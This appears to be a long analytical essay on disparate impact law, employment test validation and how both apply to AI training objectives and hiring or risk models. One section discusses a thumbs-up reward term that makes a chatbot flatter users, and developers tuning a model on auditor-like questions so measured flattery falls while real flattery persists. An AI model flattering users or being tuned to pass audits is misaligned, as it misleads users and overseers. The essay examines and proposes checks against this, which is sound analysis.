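According to the opinion, the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes, so the government may not discriminate by race or push private employers to do so. The opinion argues that disparate impact liability does push them, because nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, which exposes nearly every employer to a claim. Defending a requirement takes an expensive study and perhaps an expensive lawsuit about that study. An employer can avoid both by making its numbers balance by race, which requires making decisions with race in mind.

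The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters promotion exams, and 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed the one for lieutenants. The city threw out the results, saying that it feared a disparate impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that an employer may not take such a step without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurrence that the Court was only postponing a conflict between disparate impact and equal protection.

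The Office reads the disparate impact provisions as a tool for detecting intentional discrimination that an employer has hidden. It does not ask courts to strike the provisions down, but relies on the principle that lawyers should prefer a plausible reading of a statute that avoids constitutional problems. It takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court confined a section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

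It then sets three limits. An employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and the Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school diplomas are job related. The worker must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity. Any alternative the worker proposes must be equally effective, taking cost into account, and if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

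The weak standard follows from the purpose the Office assigns to the law. If the purpose is to catch a hidden motive, any honest and sensible reason dispels the suspicion, however poorly the rule predicts performance. The underlying dispute is whether the law is also meant to address needless barriers that nobody intended, because a stricter standard makes sense only if it is.

*Griggs* is awkward for the Office because the diploma rule that Duke Power lost over is now on the list of presumptively job-related practices. The Office replies that, given the plant's history, there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power. That is true, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though it left standing a finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose.

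The opinion's presumption changes who has to persuade as well as how much they have to show. Under the 1991 Act, an employer who says nothing at the second step loses. If courts presumed that its test was job related, the same employer would apparently win. The statutory text is fairly clear about who bears the burden of persuasion.

The Office's best Supreme Court authority is probably *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Court warned of "serious constitutional questions" if liability rested solely on a statistical disparity. The Court wanted defendants to have room to explain the valid interests behind their policies. But it still upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. And if a law lets employers defend themselves by proving necessity, a disparity alone does not make them liable.

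### Replies to the opinion

On 1 July Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, who both once chaired the EEOC, joined other past leaders of the agency in publishing a rebuttal, summarised in the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII was never only about motive, since the 1964 text also prohibits practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They note that no other justice joined Scalia's concurrence, and that *Callais* concerned electoral districts a state had deliberately drawn by race. The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, adds that the opinion ignores what Congress intended in 1991.

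The critics have the stronger argument about the statute. If Congress had wanted only to expose hidden motives, it would hardly have needed a separate claim in which motive is irrelevant, with its own defence and burden of persuasion. But this does not answer the constitutional argument, because Congress can't authorise what the Constitution forbids.

The Justice Department's opinion allows courts to infer intent from statistics and circumstances, so some of the criticism is overstated. Regan Rush, a former department official quoted in JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), complains that the opinion recognises discrimination only where somebody has confessed to it. Under the opinion, however, the law would no longer cover an unintended barrier that has a plausible excuse.

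Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, replies that the Justice Department made its claim about racial balancing "without evidence," and that the law forbids only unjustified impact. Her first point is largely right, because the department's opinion relies on court decisions and legal commentary rather than data on how often employers balance their numbers, and *Ricci* involved only one city, New Haven. *Ricci* also made balancing riskier, since an employer who does it to avoid a disparate-impact suit may now lose a suit for intentional discrimination.

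Her second point is weaker, because it assumes that employers with good tests can prove the tests are good at a bearable cost, which the opinion denies. According to Spiropoulos, employers made the same complaint in the 1980s, when they told courts that the burden was forcing them to use quotas. He also reports that many employers responded to the strict standard by dropping job requirements. Whether that is good depends on the requirement, but it is not the same as hiring by race.

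Burrows gives an example of what the weaker standard might allow. In 2021 the EEOC obtained relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected as drivers solely because of a physical ability test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. Such a test would probably still count as "rational".

### Legal force and the federal retreat

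An opinion of this kind does not amend Title VII, overrule the Supreme Court or bind federal judges, Husch Blackwell notes, and private plaintiffs can still sue. It influences the executive branch, which was already moving in the same direction. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give disparate impact low priority, and a Justice Department rule that December effectively ended such liability for recipients of federal funds under another part of the Civil Rights Act, CBS News reports.

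Three days after the Title VII opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the main federal statute on credit discrimination covers only intentional discrimination. In July the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. OPM cited the June opinion but kept its requirement that selection practices be job related and rest on sound job analysis. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the rule took effect on 31 July, with 60 days for public comment.

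The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed in August. By a 2–0 vote, it announced that it would stop bringing disparate impact claims, and it agreed to loosen some obligations from three past settlements, according to the FTC. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* goes further than the Justice Department on balancing, saying that a company has "only one reliable way" to protect itself, which is balancing. According to a footnote, the statement binds neither the commission nor the public.

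In late October the EEOC announced that it had withdrawn its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. Its rescission of the Uniform Guidelines has been under White House review since October and does not appear to have become final by early December 2026.

The guidelines never had the force of the statute. The EEOC acknowledges in a regulatory statement that Title VII lets it issue binding rules only on procedure, records and reporting. But the guidelines told employers how to prove that a test was job related, and courts had long accepted that method. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) observes that rescission would remove this safe harbour but not the liability. By the Justice Department's own reasoning, rescission could backfire. If employers balance their numbers because they can't be sure of proving a test valid, removing the accepted method of proof should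 make them balance more, at least until courts adopt the weaker standard.

The Supreme Court may eventually have to settle the matter. *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a Volokh Conspiracy post by a supporter of the opinion, predicts that the EEOC will sue firms that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact suits, which would put the constitutional question directly before the courts.

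### Why shift the burden at all?

A plaintiff normally has to prove every part of a claim. The usual reasons for an exception are that the defendant knows things the plaintiff doesn't and can produce the evidence more easily.

Both reasons apply strongly to AI objectives. The developer knows which terms the reward contained, how they were weighted and which alternatives were tried. An outsider without the model and the data can't run a retraining comparison. If critics had the burden of persuasion, a bad objective could survive just because they couldn't test it.

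The burden also affects behaviour before any dispute. A developer who expects to justify a reward will test it and keep a record of the results. But companies also have some incentive to keep their findings private. National Law Review advises employers to analyse their own workforce data under attorney-client privilege, which can keep the findings out of a plaintiff's hands. The advice is sensible for an employer, but it lets a company discover a problem and keep quiet. A burden of persuasion makes silence less attractive, because the company can't win without showing some evidence.

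One drawback is that developers with good objectives also have to produce proof. The critic should therefore have to show harm first, and that showing should be more than a formality.

Private information doesn't explain every choice about where to place the burden of proof, however. Nobody knows whether several years of talking to an agreeable chatbot makes people worse at judging their own plans, and the developer may be no better placed to find out than anyone else. Shifting the burden in such a case mostly determines who bears the risk of this shared ignorance, and that choice requires comparing how harmful the two possible mistakes would be.

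### A threshold for withdrawing an objective

Let $p$ be the probability, given all the evidence, that an objective is unjustified. Let $C_1$ be the cost of wrongly keeping it and $C_2$ the cost of wrongly dropping it. Keeping the objective has an expected cost of $pC_1$, since it is a mistake only if the objective is unjustified. Dropping it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_2$. It is better to withdraw the objective if

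$$pC_1>(1-p)C_2,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{C_2}{C_1+C_2}$$

If wrongly keeping the objective does 4 units of harm and wrongly dropping it does 1, the threshold is $1/(4+1)=0.2$. The developer has to withdraw the objective unless it can show that the objective is at least 80% likely to be justified. If both errors do equal harm, the threshold is 0.5, roughly the ordinary standard in American civil cases.

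The formula doesn't always favour the critic. If a medical chatbot helps a great many people who have no doctor, and its fault is a slightly pompous tone, $C_2$ might be four times $C_1$, and the threshold would be 0.8. The Office of Legal Counsel's position resembles a very high threshold. A threshold of 0.95 would imply that wrongly dropping a job requirement is 19 times as bad as wrongly keeping one, which is at least intelligible if one thinks that employers who drop requirements are often discriminating by race. (The match is loose, because the Office is also asking a different question, about intent.)

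The formula can also tell a decision-maker what to make of silence. Suppose that 30% of the objectives that critics successfully flag are unjustified. Suppose also that 90% of developers with justified objectives can produce good supporting evidence when asked, while 20% of developers with unjustified ones can produce something that looks just as good. These are invented numbers. If a developer produces nothing, the probability that its objective is unjustified becomes

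$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.1}\approx0.77$$

Silence counts heavily against the objective because evidence was easy to get. If evidence is so hard to get that only half of the developers with justified objectives produce any, the same calculation gives 0.41. The objective must then be removed under a threshold of 0.2, but not under one of 0.5. Requiring proof that is hard to get therefore makes silence less informative and, under a low threshold, leads to the removal of more justified objectives.

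The main difficulty is agreeing on the size of the losses. The developer will have a precise figure for retraining and lost sales, while the critic will have a vague one for harm spread over millions of conversations. The formula also assumes only two options, but a developer could often reduce the weight of a disputed term for three months while somebody studies it, which may be better than either.

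### One reward under two standards

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on the reward

$$R=r+wu$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $u$ is a prediction of whether the user will press the thumbs-up button, and $w$ is the weight on that prediction. A critic shows by retraining that the second term causes flattery. Independent graders find the following, again with invented figures:

| Weight on thumbs-up | Helpful answers | Flattering answers |
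|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 6% |

Under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, the developer can justify the term in about a page. People tend to press the button when an answer has helped them, the data cost almost nothing to collect, and helpfulness is a legitimate aim, so the term is plainly rational and convenient. The developer doesn't need the graders, and proof from the critic that users also reward pleasant but false answers would make little difference.

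The *Lanning* standard would require the developer to show that the chatbot falls below a minimum acceptable quality without the term. The developer would also have to show that a weight of 0.2 is needed to reach that minimum, just as SEPTA had to defend its 12-minute cutoff. The developer could justify the term if the minimum is 80% helpful answers, but not if it is 75%, because the chatbot meets that minimum without the term.

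It is unclear who should set the minimum level of performance. Police work has a natural one, because an officer must be able to reach a colleague in time to help. A general chatbot has nothing similar, so each side will propose the figure that suits it. It also seems wrong to ignore improvements above the minimum, since three more helpful answers in every hundred are a real benefit to users.

A middle standard would suit AI objectives better. The developer would have to persuade the decision-maker, using measurements that don't depend on the reward, that the disputed term improves what it is supposed to improve by enough to matter. This combines the burden of persuasion in the 1991 Act with something like the strength of justification that *Wards Cove* required. The thumbs-up term would pass if the graders were reliable and a three-point gain counted as enough to matter. The critic could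 then argue that a lower weight or another signal would give most of the gain with less flattery.

### Would strict review lead developers to tune the statistic?

A claim much like the one about racial balancing applies to AI. A developer under review can justify its objective, change it, or keep it and reduce the measured harm. Strict review makes the objective harder to justify. If reducing the measured harm is easy and enough to end the inquiry, many developers will do that instead.

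The crudest way to meet a hiring threshold would be to add points to one group's scores, which the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits for employment tests. A vendor could instead train many versions of a model and keep whichever has a selection ratio just above 0.8, without asking whether supervisor ratings were a sensible target. A chatbot developer could train on questions like the auditor's until the flattery rate on that test fell from 6% to 1%, while the rate in ordinary conversations was still 5%.

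The incentive to patch the result is probably stronger for AI developers than it was for the employers Spiropoulos describes. An employer could drop a diploma requirement by changing a job advertisement. A developer who changes a reward has to repeat at least part of the training and test the system again, so patching the result may look like less work.

The Justice Department is right about the direction of the incentive. Its remedy removes the need to tune the statistic by letting a developer justify anything with a page of plausible reasons, but that also removes the need to fix the objective. The constitutional objection mostly doesn't apply to a chatbot that flatters everybody, since the developer has no racial numbers to balance.

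Better rules could reduce the incentive to tune the harm statistic without weakening the standard. Once a critic has shown harm, a later improvement in the statistic should not end the developer's duty to justify the objective. The auditor should measure the harm again on questions the developer hasn't seen. A developer who changes the objective and shows that this reduced the harm should get credit for it, because otherwise fixing the objective would be treated no better than patching the statistic. These rules wouldn't affect a developer who tunes the statistic before anyone complains, since the critic may then never get past the first step of showing harm.

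## Validation studies in employment testing

An employer who has the burden of persuasion usually defends a hiring test with a validation study, which checks whether people's scores support the decisions the employer bases on them. The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) describe three kinds of study and apply to any test with a disparate impact. The Justice Department considers the Guidelines' requirements unlawful, but the methods come from psychology, and an employer would need something like them anyway to find out whether its test worked.

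### Three ways to validate a test

Suppose an insurance company wants to test applicants for jobs as claims handlers.

The insurer could use *criterion-related validation*, which compares test scores with a measure of job performance, called the criterion. It might give its handlers an arithmetic test and see whether those with high scores make fewer payment errors. This is the most direct evidence, but it requires many people. With 20 handlers, the correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and few hiring tests predict performance that well. A small firm's study will therefore usually fail to reach significance even if the test is good. In larger firms, the usual weakness is the criterion.

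In *content validation*, the employer shows that the test is a representative sample of the work, for instance by giving would-be claims handlers a folder of invented claims and asking them to calculate the payments. This requires no data on job performance. The EEOC expects the task, setting and difficulty to resemble the real job closely. An employer can't rely mainly on content validation to defend a test of intelligence, personality, judgment or leadership, or of skills that people learn on the job. A typical failure is to test whatever fits easily on paper. The folder of claims would be a poor sample of the job if handlers spent most of the day on the phone with upset customers.

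*Construct validation* applies when a test is meant to measure a trait. The insurer might buy a test of attention to detail because it believes good handlers have that trait. It would have to define the trait, show that the test measures it, and show that the trait matters for important parts of the job. The last step normally requires a criterion-related study, so construct validation usually includes criterion-related validation and adds the first two steps. The EEOC warned employers in 1978 that construct validation would be "extensive and arduous."

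Construct validation often fails because employers assume a test measures what its name says. A test sold as a measure of attention to detail may mostly measure reading speed. Under the guidelines, employers cannot show validity by citing a test's name, its advertising, testimonials, the seller's credentials or how many other firms use it.

Psychologists now tend to treat the three as kinds of evidence for a single argument, an approach associated with Samuel Messick and Michael Kane.

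### A criterion-related study from start to finish

The insurer decides to run a criterion-related study of a 40-question arithmetic test. (The figures are invented.) The study begins with a job analysis. An analyst watches handlers work, interviews them, lists their tasks, and records why each task matters, such as the time it takes or the consequences of getting it wrong.

The insurer then chooses an outcome measure. The EEOC lets employers skip the full job analysis if they use output, error rate, lateness, absence or length of service and can show that the measure is important in that job. This rule is slightly too lenient on length of service, since people also stay in jobs because they have no better option. An overall performance rating is acceptable only if a study of the job shows that it is appropriate. The insurer chooses supervisor ratings from 1 to 5. It gives supervisors written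 instructions and doesn't show them the test scores, because a supervisor who knows that an employee scored badly may rate that employee lower.

Next the insurer needs a sample. In a *predictive* study, it would test all its applicants, keep the scores secret, hire as before, and collect ratings a year later. In a *concurrent* study, it would test the handlers it already has. This is much faster, but current employees have practised the work and have nothing at stake in the test. The guidelines accept either design if the people in the study resemble the usual applicants as closely as feasible, including by race and sex.

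The insurer tests 100 current handlers and finds a correlation of 0.25 between scores and ratings. A correlation of 0 means that scores and ratings have no linear relationship, and 1 means that scores predict ratings perfectly. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 means that about 58% of handlers with above-average scores have above-average ratings, compared with 42% of those with below-average scores.

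The EEOC generally counts a test as related to the outcome measure if a correlation at least as strong as the one observed would occur by chance no more than one time in twenty. With 100 people, any correlation above about 0.20 meets this standard, so the insurer's test qualifies. With 10,000 people, 0.02 would be enough. For that reason, the guidelines call for close review when a test with a large disparate impact has a low correlation from a big sample. They set no minimum correlation, so much depends on the reviewer's judgment.

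A statistically significant result is also weaker evidence if the insurer tried many tests and reported the best. If it tried 20 unrelated, useless tests, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant correlation. The guidelines warn against this, and also against judging a weighted combination of measures on the same sample used to choose the best weights.

Training a hiring model mostly involves choosing weights, so the warning applies to it even more strongly. If an employer fits an ordinary least-squares formula to 100 employees using 50 meaningless inputs, its predictions will typically correlate with those employees' ratings at about 0.7. For new employees, the correlation will be around zero. The remedy is cross-validation, which tests the formula on people whose data were not used to fit it.

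The insurer must also justify how it uses the scores. A pass mark should normally match what people expect of an acceptable worker in that job. Duke Power set its marks near the national median for high school graduates, without any such basis. If ranking applicants would have a greater disparate impact than a suitable pass mark, the insurer needs stronger evidence for ranking, because it must show that applicants who score 38 tend to do the job better than those who score 30. Employers usually buy hiring models to rank people, so evidence that the lowest-scoring applicants do badly would not be enough to justify that use.

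Finally, the insurer keeps each handler's score, ratings, age, sex, race and experience, without names, and records which supervisor gave each rating. An outsider could then redo the calculation. The study has no fixed expiry date, but the insurer should review it if the job or the labour market changes.

If the insurer bought the test, it could rely on the seller's study instead. It would have to show that the people in that study did substantially the same major tasks as its handlers. The study should also normally include evidence about fairness to the groups in the insurer's labour market. The insurer remains responsible if the seller's evidence is inadequate.

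### Correcting the correlation

A raw correlation often understates how well a test predicts, and psychologists commonly make two corrections.

One is for an unreliable outcome measure. If two supervisors rate the same handlers, they will often disagree, and random disagreement weakens the correlation with anything else. The correlation between the two supervisors' ratings is an estimate of the ratings' reliability. If $r$ is the raw correlation between the test and the ratings, and $r_{yy}$ is the reliability, the corrected correlation is

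$$r_c=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{yy}}}$$

With a raw correlation of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.52, this gives $0.25/0.72\approx0.35$. The insurer cares more about how well its handlers work than about whether a particular supervisor notices, so the higher figure is in principle more relevant.

However, the correction grows as the ratings become less reliable. With a reliability of 0.30, the same raw correlation becomes 0.46, so an employer can make its test look better by using a low estimate of reliability. The formula also assumes that errors in the ratings are random. It can't remove a prejudice that supervisors share, and if the test correlates with that prejudice, the correction magnifies the false result.

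The other correction is for *range restriction*. If an employer has been turning away people with low scores, its current staff will have similar scores, and a study of them will find a weaker correlation than a study of all applicants would. Let $U$ be the standard deviation of applicants' scores (a measure of how spread out they are) divided by the standard deviation of employees' scores. If the employer selected people on the test itself, the correction is

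$$r_c'=\frac{r_cU}{\sqrt{1+r_c^2(U^2-1)}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points among applicants and 6 among the insurer's handlers, so $U$ is 1.67. The correlation then rises from 0.35 to 0.52, so the two corrections together more than double the original 0.25.

The result depends heavily on the applicants' standard deviation. If the insurer took the figure of 10 from the seller's national statistics, and the standard deviation among its own applicants was only 7, the right answer would be about 0.40. The formula also assumes that scores and performance have the same linear relationship among people the insurer never hired.

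A dispute about range restriction has changed the standard estimate of how well cognitive tests, which measure general reasoning ability, predict job performance. For decades, psychologists put the corrected correlation between test scores and performance at about 0.51. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered it to 0.31. They argued that earlier researchers had corrected many studies for far more restriction than had probably occurred. In a concurrent study, which tests current employees, the employer usually hasn't used the test to hire them, so their scores should vary almost as much as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues recommended correcting only when there is a credible estimate of the restriction.

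Oh, Le, and Roth (2023) replied that current employees can be considerably more alike than applicants even in concurrent studies, so making no correction understates how well the tests predict. Sackett and colleagues defended their position in a further reply. Their rule of making no correction without good data seems right where the employer has to prove its case, because the correction supplies a figure for people nobody observed. But the rule doesn't show that the true figure is 0.31.

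Under the same bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.51 means that 67% of people with above-average scores would perform above average, compared with 60% for a correlation of 0.31. Cognitive tests are still useful at the lower correlation, but they give an employer a weaker justification for a large disparate impact. In the revised estimates, structured interviews, which put the same questions to every applicant, predicted performance better than cognitive tests.

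### Contaminated and incomplete outcome measures

An outcome measure is *contaminated* if it reflects things other than good work, and *incomplete* if it leaves out part of the work. If the insurer counted claims closed per day, the count would be contaminated by luck, because some handlers get easier claims, and incomplete, because it doesn't measure whether the decisions were right. A test could predict that count well by picking out people who reject claims without reading them.

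Contamination can make a useless test look valid. Suppose one-fifth of the variation in supervisors' ratings comes from a liking for polished speech, which has nothing to do with the job. A vocabulary test correlates with polished speech at 0.5 and with actual job performance at zero. Its correlation with the ratings will be $0.5\times\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.22$, which is statistically significant in a study of 100 people. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.52, correcting for their unreliability raises the correlation to 0.31, the same as the revised estimate for cognitive tests.

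Supervisors' ratings can be reliable and still be biased, because two supervisors who both like polished speech will agree with each other. To detect the bias, the insurer has to compare the ratings with something that doesn't depend on supervisors' impressions, such as a second check of completed claims by reviewers who don't know who handled them.

The EEOC asks employers to examine every outcome measure for factors that would unfairly change any group's scores, and to take particular care if groups differ in measured performance. But an employer can describe the steps it took to prevent bias without showing that they worked. This is the weakest part of the guidelines when applied to an AI objective, because the outcome measure is what the developer has trained the model to predict.

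### Albemarle's study

In *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a validation study partly because of its outcome measure. Albemarle ran a paper mill in North Carolina and allowed only white employees into its skilled lines of work until the 1960s. It required applicants for those lines to pass the Beta, a nonverbal intelligence test, and the Wonderlic, which Duke Power had also used. Shortly before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist, who compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' judgments of who did the better job.

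Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the Supreme Court, found the supervisors' standard "extremely vague and fatally open to divergent interpretations." Nobody could tell what the supervisors had considered, or whether they had all considered the same things.

The results were also patchy. The Beta had a significant correlation with the judgments in only three of eight lines of work. The Wonderlic came in two versions that should have been interchangeable, but in four groups of jobs one version had a significant correlation and the other did not. In two groups neither did. The Court may have made too much of this pattern. The groups were small, and a test with a modest real correlation will reach significance in some small groups but not in others. But the same is true of a test that doesn't work, and Albemarle had to show that its tests did work.

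Another problem was that the psychologist had studied jobs near the top of the lines of progression, while the company used the tests to fill jobs at the bottom. His subjects were experienced white workers, although the applicants included inexperienced people and Black people. The Court relied on an earlier version of the EEOC's guidelines. Under the 1978 version, an employer may judge applicants by the demands of a higher job if most of those who stay will probably reach it within a reasonable time, seldom more than five years. It may not do so if applicants would learn the necessary skills mainly on the job. An employer that trains a model to find future managers and uses it to hire clerks could easily repeat Albemarle's mistake.

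Chief Justice Burger, who wrote *Griggs*, objected that the majority had deferred too much to guidelines that were not formal regulations. Justice Harry Blackmun worried that applying the guidelines too rigidly would push employers towards quotas. The Office of Legal Counsel made a similar argument half a century later.

### Does a score mean the same thing for every group?

A test can predict well overall and still mislead about one group. To check for this *differential prediction*, the insurer can fit a formula that allows the groups to differ:

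$$y=a+bx+cg+dxg$$

Here $y$ is the predicted rating, $x$ is the test score, and $g$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. If $c$ and $d$ are both zero, a given score predicts the same rating for women and men. A nonzero $c$ moves the women's line up or down, and a nonzero $d$ gives it a different slope.

Suppose the insurer finds $a=2$, $b=0.05$, $c=0.3$ and $d=0$. The formula predicts a rating of 3.2 for a man who scores 24, and 3.3 for a woman who scores 20. With a pass mark of 24, the insurer would accept the man and reject the woman, even though her predicted rating is higher.

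The EEOC lets an employer in this position choose whether to replace the test, revise it, or change how it uses the scores so that people's chances of selection match their chances of success on the job. The 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race or sex makes the last option harder to use.

Small samples can hide a difference between groups. If the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.25 among 150 men and 0.05 among 40 women, the difference is not significant ($z\approx1.1$), even though the test may be almost useless for the women. Because studies comparing groups need large numbers, the guidelines generally call for them only from test developers and from employers with many people in the same job. A small employer can keep using an otherwise valid test without such a study. An AI vendor with data from many employers would have less reason to omit one.

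Equal prediction also has limits as a standard of fairness. Suppose one formula fits two groups perfectly, test scores have a 0.3 correlation with job performance within each group, and the groups' average scores are one standard deviation apart. The formula then predicts a performance gap of only 0.3 standard deviations. If the employer sets the pass mark at the higher-scoring group's average score, 50% of that group and 16% of the other will pass, even though about 38% of the lower-scoring group would exceed the higher-scoring group's average performance. A test with a weaker correlation would reject more people who would perform that well.

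Under the guidelines, a test may be unfair if score differences are "not reflected in differences in a measure of job performance". It is unclear whether this includes score differences that are only partly reflected in job performance.

The check also uses the same ratings as the rest of the study. If the test and the supervisors both underrate women to the same degree, $c$ and $d$ can come out as zero even though the bias harms women.

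### Thirty-four essential items

The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. A report that omits one is incomplete unless the employer shows that the information was irrelevant or unavailable for reasons beyond its control. The Office calls the requirements onerous and the studies costly, and cites a 192-page manual that employers use to understand the rules. It argues that these rules discourage firms from trying new ways of hiring.

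The 34 items are less of a burden than they sound. One is the name, address and telephone number of someone who can answer questions, and another is the dates and places of the study. About a dozen apply only in certain cases, such as when the employer uses a pass mark or relies on unpublished research. The EEOC also lets firms with 100 or fewer employees keep much simpler records.

Most of the remaining items are required because leaving them out could hide something. A reader needs the rating form to tell whether the supervisors' standard was as vague as Albemarle's, and a list of the alternatives the employer investigated to tell whether it ignored a less harmful one. The Office cites the requirement to explain statistical adjustments for reliability and range restriction as an example of excessive detail. But the same item requires the employer to report the uncorrected correlation. Without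 it, a reader could see the insurer's adjusted figure of 0.52 and not know that the study had found 0.25.

The complaint about cost is stronger. A firm with 150 employees, 12 of them claims handlers, can't run a useful criterion-related study, however complete its paperwork. The guidelines let such a firm change the test to remove the disparate impact, borrow a study from elsewhere or justify the test in some other lawful way, but the last option is vague. It would make sense to ask less of small employers and more of the vendors who sell them tests. An AI developer could keep many of the records at little cost, since training software can log the data, weights and results automatically.

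### A validation file for a target variable

A file for a hiring model's target variable has to show that the supervisor ratings are worth predicting. For the insurer, it might contain the following:

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Purpose and job analysis | What handlers do, which tasks matter most and why, and which of those tasks the ratings cover |
| Choice of target | The other outcomes considered, such as payment errors or length of service, and how the ranking of applicants and the disparate impact change under each |
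| Making of the ratings | The form, the instructions, who rated whom, whether raters had seen test or model scores, and how far two raters agree |
| Independent check | How well ratings match the quality of completed claims, judged by reviewers who don't know who did the work |
| Groups | Whether employees from different groups whose work is equally good get equal ratings, with the number of people in each group |
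| Prediction | Raw correlations on employees whose data played no part in training, any corrected figures beside them, and the reason for each correction |
| Use | Whether the employer ranks applicants or sets a pass mark, and the evidence for that use |
| Review | The data and model version, and the changes in the job or the ratings that would require a new study |

The independent check matters most because, without it, a model trained on ratings that undervalue disabled workers, as in Barocas and Selbst's example, could still have an excellent validation file. If the insurer's reviewers found that disabled handlers processed claims as accurately as their colleagues but were rated half a point lower, the insurer would have to correct the ratings or choose another target before training the model.

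The employer should also keep the model's predictions from influencing future ratings. If supervisors can see that the model predicted a 4.5 for a new handler, they may give that handler the benefit of the doubt. The next version would then learn from ratings that the previous version had influenced, and it would appear more accurate without predicting performance any better.

The insurer has no ratings for the people it rejected, so even a careful file will have a gap. It could fill part of that gap by hiring a few applicants at random from just below the model's usual cut-off and rating their performance. The guidelines don't require an employer to hire anybody for a study, so the insurer could decline, but it should then state in the file that it has no direct evidence about those applicants.

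## Validity theory and the choice of a prediction target

Checking supervisor ratings against a second review of completed claims makes sense only if the ratings can be wrong. Early test theorists had no way to express that concern. In their view, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises it, a test was valid for whatever it predicted. A test that correlated with supervisor ratings was valid for those ratings, and the theory did not address whether the ratings measured good work. Psychologists later developed a better account, which applies directly to the target variable of a prediction model.

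### Validity as a claim about a use

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl considered attributes such as anxiety, for which psychologists had no outcome measure they fully trusted. They called such an attribute a *construct*. They proposed stating a theory that connects the construct to other constructs and to observable things, and then testing the theory's predictions. If the insurer's test really measures attention to detail, handlers with high scores should find more of the errors planted in a sample file, and extra reading time should barely change who scores well. If those predictions fail, either the test or the theory is wrong, and the insurer has to work out which.

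In 1989, Samuel Messick unified the separate kinds of validity. He argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, so the same measurement can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of a kitchen designer who measures a client's standing height to decide how high to set the worktop. The measurement may be accurate, but it is the wrong one to use if the client uses a wheelchair.

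Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity, which is the most disputed part of his account. In his view, a bad consequence counts against validity only if it arises because the test leaves out part of the construct or picks up something else. If an accurate strength test passes more men than women, the gap alone doesn't make the test invalid. Jacobs and Wallach go further and hold that nobody should use a measurement whose consequences would compromise values we want to uphold. Messick's version is closer to disparate impact law, in which harm prompts an inquiry but a good justification can still answer it.

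### Kane's chain, applied to arrest records

Michael Kane treats validation as an argument with four steps, each of which needs its own evidence. *Scoring* goes from an observed performance to a score, and *generalisation* goes from that score to how the person would do on similar tasks. *Extrapolation* goes from there to performance in the real world, and the last step goes from that to a decision.

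Suppose a developer builds a model to tell judges which defendants would commit a crime if released, and trains it to predict arrests. COMPAS, a risk tool that many American courts have used, works much like this. Its documentation, which Jacobs and Wallach quote, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years."

The scoring link converts police files into a label of 1 for defendants with a new arrest and 0 for the rest. A clerk might match a file to the wrong person or miss an arrest in another state, but an auditor can check a sample of files and count the mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that failed at this link. It could count £1,000 paid on 30 March and £1,000 paid on 29 April as a single month's income, and cut the claimant's benefit.

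The generalisation link is the inference from these defendants and these two years to similar people at other times, and it holds only if the new cases resemble the old ones. The Public Safety Assessment, another risk tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that violent reoffending in some places that use the tool is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead to too much detention. But a county can find this out from its own records and adjust.

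Extrapolation, from arrests to crimes, is the link that breaks. If $A$ is an arrest and $O$ is an offence, then

$$P(A)=P(O)\,P(A\mid O)+P(\text{no }O)\,P(A\mid\text{no }O)$$

Only $P(O)$ describes what the judge wants to know. The two conditional probabilities depend heavily on the police. In an invented example, 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence. The first neighbourhood has more patrols, and police there arrest 50% of those who offend and 2% of those who don't. In the second, they arrest 25% and 1%. The arrest rates are then 11.6% and 5.8%, so a model trained on arrests will treat people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous.

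The usual checks won't catch this. If the developer tests the model on new defendants, it will predict their arrests just as well, because the same police make those arrests. More data will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

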